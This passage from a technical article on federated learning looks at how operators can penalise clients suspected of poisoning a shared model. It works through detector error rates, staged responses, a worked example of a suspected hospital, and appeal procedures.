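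### Would clients behave differently?

Experiments with these schemes mostly measure how a penalty affects the model or an attacker's balance, because the researchers decide in advance who attacks. Gao and colleagues, for example, compared FIFL with four other ways of dividing rewards and found that the system's revenue with FIFL was 0.2% to 3.4% higher when clients were reliable and more than 46.7% higher when some were attackers. The simulated attackers couldn't respond to a fine by stopping, so the larger gain shows the value of detecting and removing attackers, not of deterring them.

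*Privacy-Preserving Blockchain-Based Federated Learning for IoT Devices* (2019) compares the earnings of an honest client with those of a client that poisons the model in a chosen round. A client caught poisoning loses reputation and earns less afterwards. This shows that the scheme makes poisoning less profitable if detection works, but not that any attacker would stop poisoning as a result.

*SettleFL* (2026) uses game theory, rather than an experiment, to analyze disputes over rewards, where a client might submit a false challenge to take money that belongs to others. A client whose false challenge fails receives its reward *R*, minus a penalty *P* and transaction costs *C*. Without the challenge it would have received *R* − *C*, so it earns more by being honest.

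That comparison assumes the false challenge fails. If it fails with probability *q* and otherwise gains the client *S*, the penalty has to be more than

*S*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

For a gain of $1,000, this is $53 if 95% of false challenges fail and $1,000 if half of them do. In a dispute about arithmetic, *q* can be close to 1 because anyone can repeat the calculation. Poisoning is much harder to prove, so the same argument is weaker for fining a client over a suspicious update.

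### Why a good detector accuses so many innocent clients

With five attackers among 100 clients, the earlier detector with a 5% error rate flags 4.75 attackers and 4.75 benign clients on average, so half of the flagged clients are benign.

Before the test, the odds that a given client is malicious are 1 to 19. An attacker is 19 times as likely to be flagged as a benign client (95% divided by 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent flag raises them to 19 to 1, or 95%. Requiring both flags would lower the share of attackers caught from 95% to about 90%, which seems worthwhile because it would spare nearly every benign client.

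The trouble is the word "independent". Suppose five of the 95 benign clients have unusual data and the detector flags each of them 80% of the time. It flags the other 90 less than 1% of the time, so the overall false positive rate is still 5%. The table shows how much protection repeated flags provide in each case:

| Flags required | Attackers flagged | Precision if false flags are independent | Precision if five clients have unusual data |
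|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.75 | 50% | 50% |
| Two out of two | 4.51 | 95% | 58% |
| Three out of three | 4.29 | 99.7% | 63% |

Requiring a second flag clears almost all the ordinary clients, but it hardly separates attackers from clients with unusual data, because attackers are only 1.2 times as likely to be flagged again (95% versus 80%). Repeating the same test mainly confirms that the hospital's patients are still unusual. The operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as an expert's check of the hospital's labels. A second algorithm that also measures distance from the average is unlikely to be different enough.

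Operators also have to count flags over a fixed number of tests. Suppose the detector runs in every round, false flags are independent, and the operator penalises any client that ever collects two flags. After 20 rounds, about 26% of benign clients will have at least two. The operator will have penalised 25 benign clients along with the five attackers, so precision will be 17%, which is lower than if the operator had acted on a single flag from a single round.

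### Matching the response to the evidence

These error rates suggest responding in stages, with the penalty increasing only as the evidence improves. This is an untested proposal, and none of the schemes above uses this exact sequence.

| What the operator knows | Justified response | Cost of a mistake to an honest client |
|---|---|---|
| One of the client's groups failed | Leave the group's sum out of the round and retest its members in other groups | One round's contribution |
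| The client's groups keep failing with different partners | Suspend the client or hold back its reward | A delay, if it later receives the money |
| Evidence about this client in particular supports the accusation, and the client has had a chance to contest it | Impose a fine, take the deposit or expel the client | Money, reputation and access to the model |

The operator can protect the model at the first step, so it need not rush to the third. Huang and colleagues also mention an intermediate option of gradually reducing a suspected attacker's learning rate instead of removing the attacker at once.

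A client that fails a zero-knowledge proof needs no retests, because the failed proof concerns that client alone. It should still have a chance to show that a software fault caused the failure before it loses money.

### One hospital under suspicion

Suppose Hospital H is one of 100 clients, five of which are malicious and attack in every round. The server tests clients in random groups of ten, and its test flags 95% of contaminated groups and 5% of clean ones. Each client earns $50 a round and has left a deposit of $1,200.

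In the first round, H's group fails and the server discards its sum. The failed groups contain, on average, 4.75 attackers and about 38 honest clients, so the chance that H is malicious is only 11%. The server therefore still pays all ten members of the group.

For the retest, the server groups H with nine clients whose groups passed. These partners are probably honest, so another failure is much stronger evidence against H than a failure in a random group would be. H sends a new update so that the server can't recover it by subtraction. An honest H would fail this retest only about 8.5% of the time, either because the test gave a wrong result or because a partner was an attacker whose group had passed earlier.

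H's new group fails, which raises the chance that H is malicious to 59%. The server repeats the retest with nine other partners, and that group fails too:

| Stage | Attackers still under suspicion | Honest clients still under suspicion | Chance that a suspect is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original group failed | 4.75 | 37.7 | 11% |
| The first retest also failed | 4.51 | 3.2 | 59% |
| The second retest also failed | 4.29 | 0.3 | 94% |

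Retesting all 42 suspects once would take about seven rounds, because only about 57 clients were in groups that passed, enough to give six suspects nine partners each per round. Clients not in a retest can keep training in ordinary groups, provided the server keeps testing those groups' sums.

The 94% chance that H is malicious holds only if H's own data don't affect the test. If the federation also contains five honest hospitals whose data make any group fail at least 80% of the time, the chance is no more than 63%, as in the last row of the earlier table. The operator therefore suspends H instead of fining it, and puts its pay in a separate account while an auditor investigates. If the investigation takes four rounds, the account will hold $200.

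H is suspected of mislabelling melanomas as harmless moles, so the auditor asks a dermatologist to check 50 randomly chosen melanoma images from H's training data. Suppose honest hospitals mislabel 2% of such images and attackers mislabel at least 20%. The auditor will uphold the accusation if five or more labels are wrong. An honest hospital has a 0.3% chance of getting that many wrong, while an attacker has at least a 98% chance.

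If H has four or fewer wrong labels, the chance that it is malicious falls from 63% to about 3%. The operator lets H return and pays it the $200. If H has five or more, the chance rises to 99.8%, and the operator can reasonably take the deposit after giving H an opportunity to respond.

The audit is informative because unusual patients wouldn't explain wrong labels. H should have published a hash of its training data before the first round, so that it can't show the auditor a clean set of images it never used. An audit of labels would miss an attacker that altered its update directly. To check for that, the auditor would have to repeat H's training on the hashed data and compare the result with the update H sent.

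These steps would catch about 84% of attackers. The smallest fine that would deter an attack worth *g* would be about 1.19*g*, compared with 1.63*g* for fining whole groups in the earlier example. The $1,200 deposit is just enough to deter an attack worth $1,000. An ordinary honest hospital would expect to lose about one cent to wrongful fines, compared with $630 under the group penalty.

A hospital with unusual data would do less well, because it has at least a 51% chance of failing all three group tests. The audit would almost always clear it, so its main risk is suspension. The operator could reduce that risk by auditing known outliers before training starts.

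Like SMTFL's scores, the sequence works poorly against an attacker that misbehaves only occasionally. A client that attacks in a quarter of rounds will probably pass one of its retests and go unpunished, although the server will discard most of its harmful updates. A longer record would distinguish this attacker from an ordinary honest client, since over 40 retests with partners from groups that passed, the attacker would fail about 12 and the honest client about three. But an honest hospital with unusual data would fail at least 32 and look much guiltier than the attacker, so a longer record cannot replace the audit.

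### Contesting a finding and undoing a mistake

To contest an accusation, a client needs to see the results that led to it, the test settings and the update the server says the client sent. *RollupFL* (Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of keeping such records. In one, the server logs the updates, and in the other, clients sign their updates and a blockchain stores the records. With 30% of clients malicious, the signed records scored 0.95 for attribution and 0.92 for detecting tampering, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 for the server's log.

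Those figures support using signed records rather than a log that the server can rewrite, but a high attribution score is not enough to justify a fine. A signature can show which client sent an update, but the auditor still has to decide whether the update was malicious. Accusations are also more reliable when 30% of clients are attackers than they would be in most rounds of a well-run consortium. At that share, the detector with 5% errors would have a precision of 89% instead of 50%.

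Whoever decides the appeal should not gain from the result, so an operator that keeps forfeited deposits should not decide it. The other clients have a smaller conflict of interest under BlockFLA's rule. With 100 clients and deposits of $1,200, each of the others gains about $12 when one client loses its deposit. A consortium could instead pay fines into a fund for repairing the model and appoint an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the verdict.

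A smart contract can distribute a deposit before anyone has examined the evidence, and 99 clients may be slow to return their $12. The contract could instead freeze the deposit until the deadline for appeals has passed. In RollupFL the audit happens after training, so a scheme that relied on it would have to hold deposits at least until the audit.

If H wins its appeal, the operator should return its money and delete the flags from its record, or they will count against H the next time a group fails. The operator should also restore H's reputation directly, since under the moving average described earlier H might need 15 good rounds to earn it back. It should tell any partners that heard about the accusation that H was cleared. H may also need extra rounds of training, because the model was not trained on its patients' data while H was suspended.
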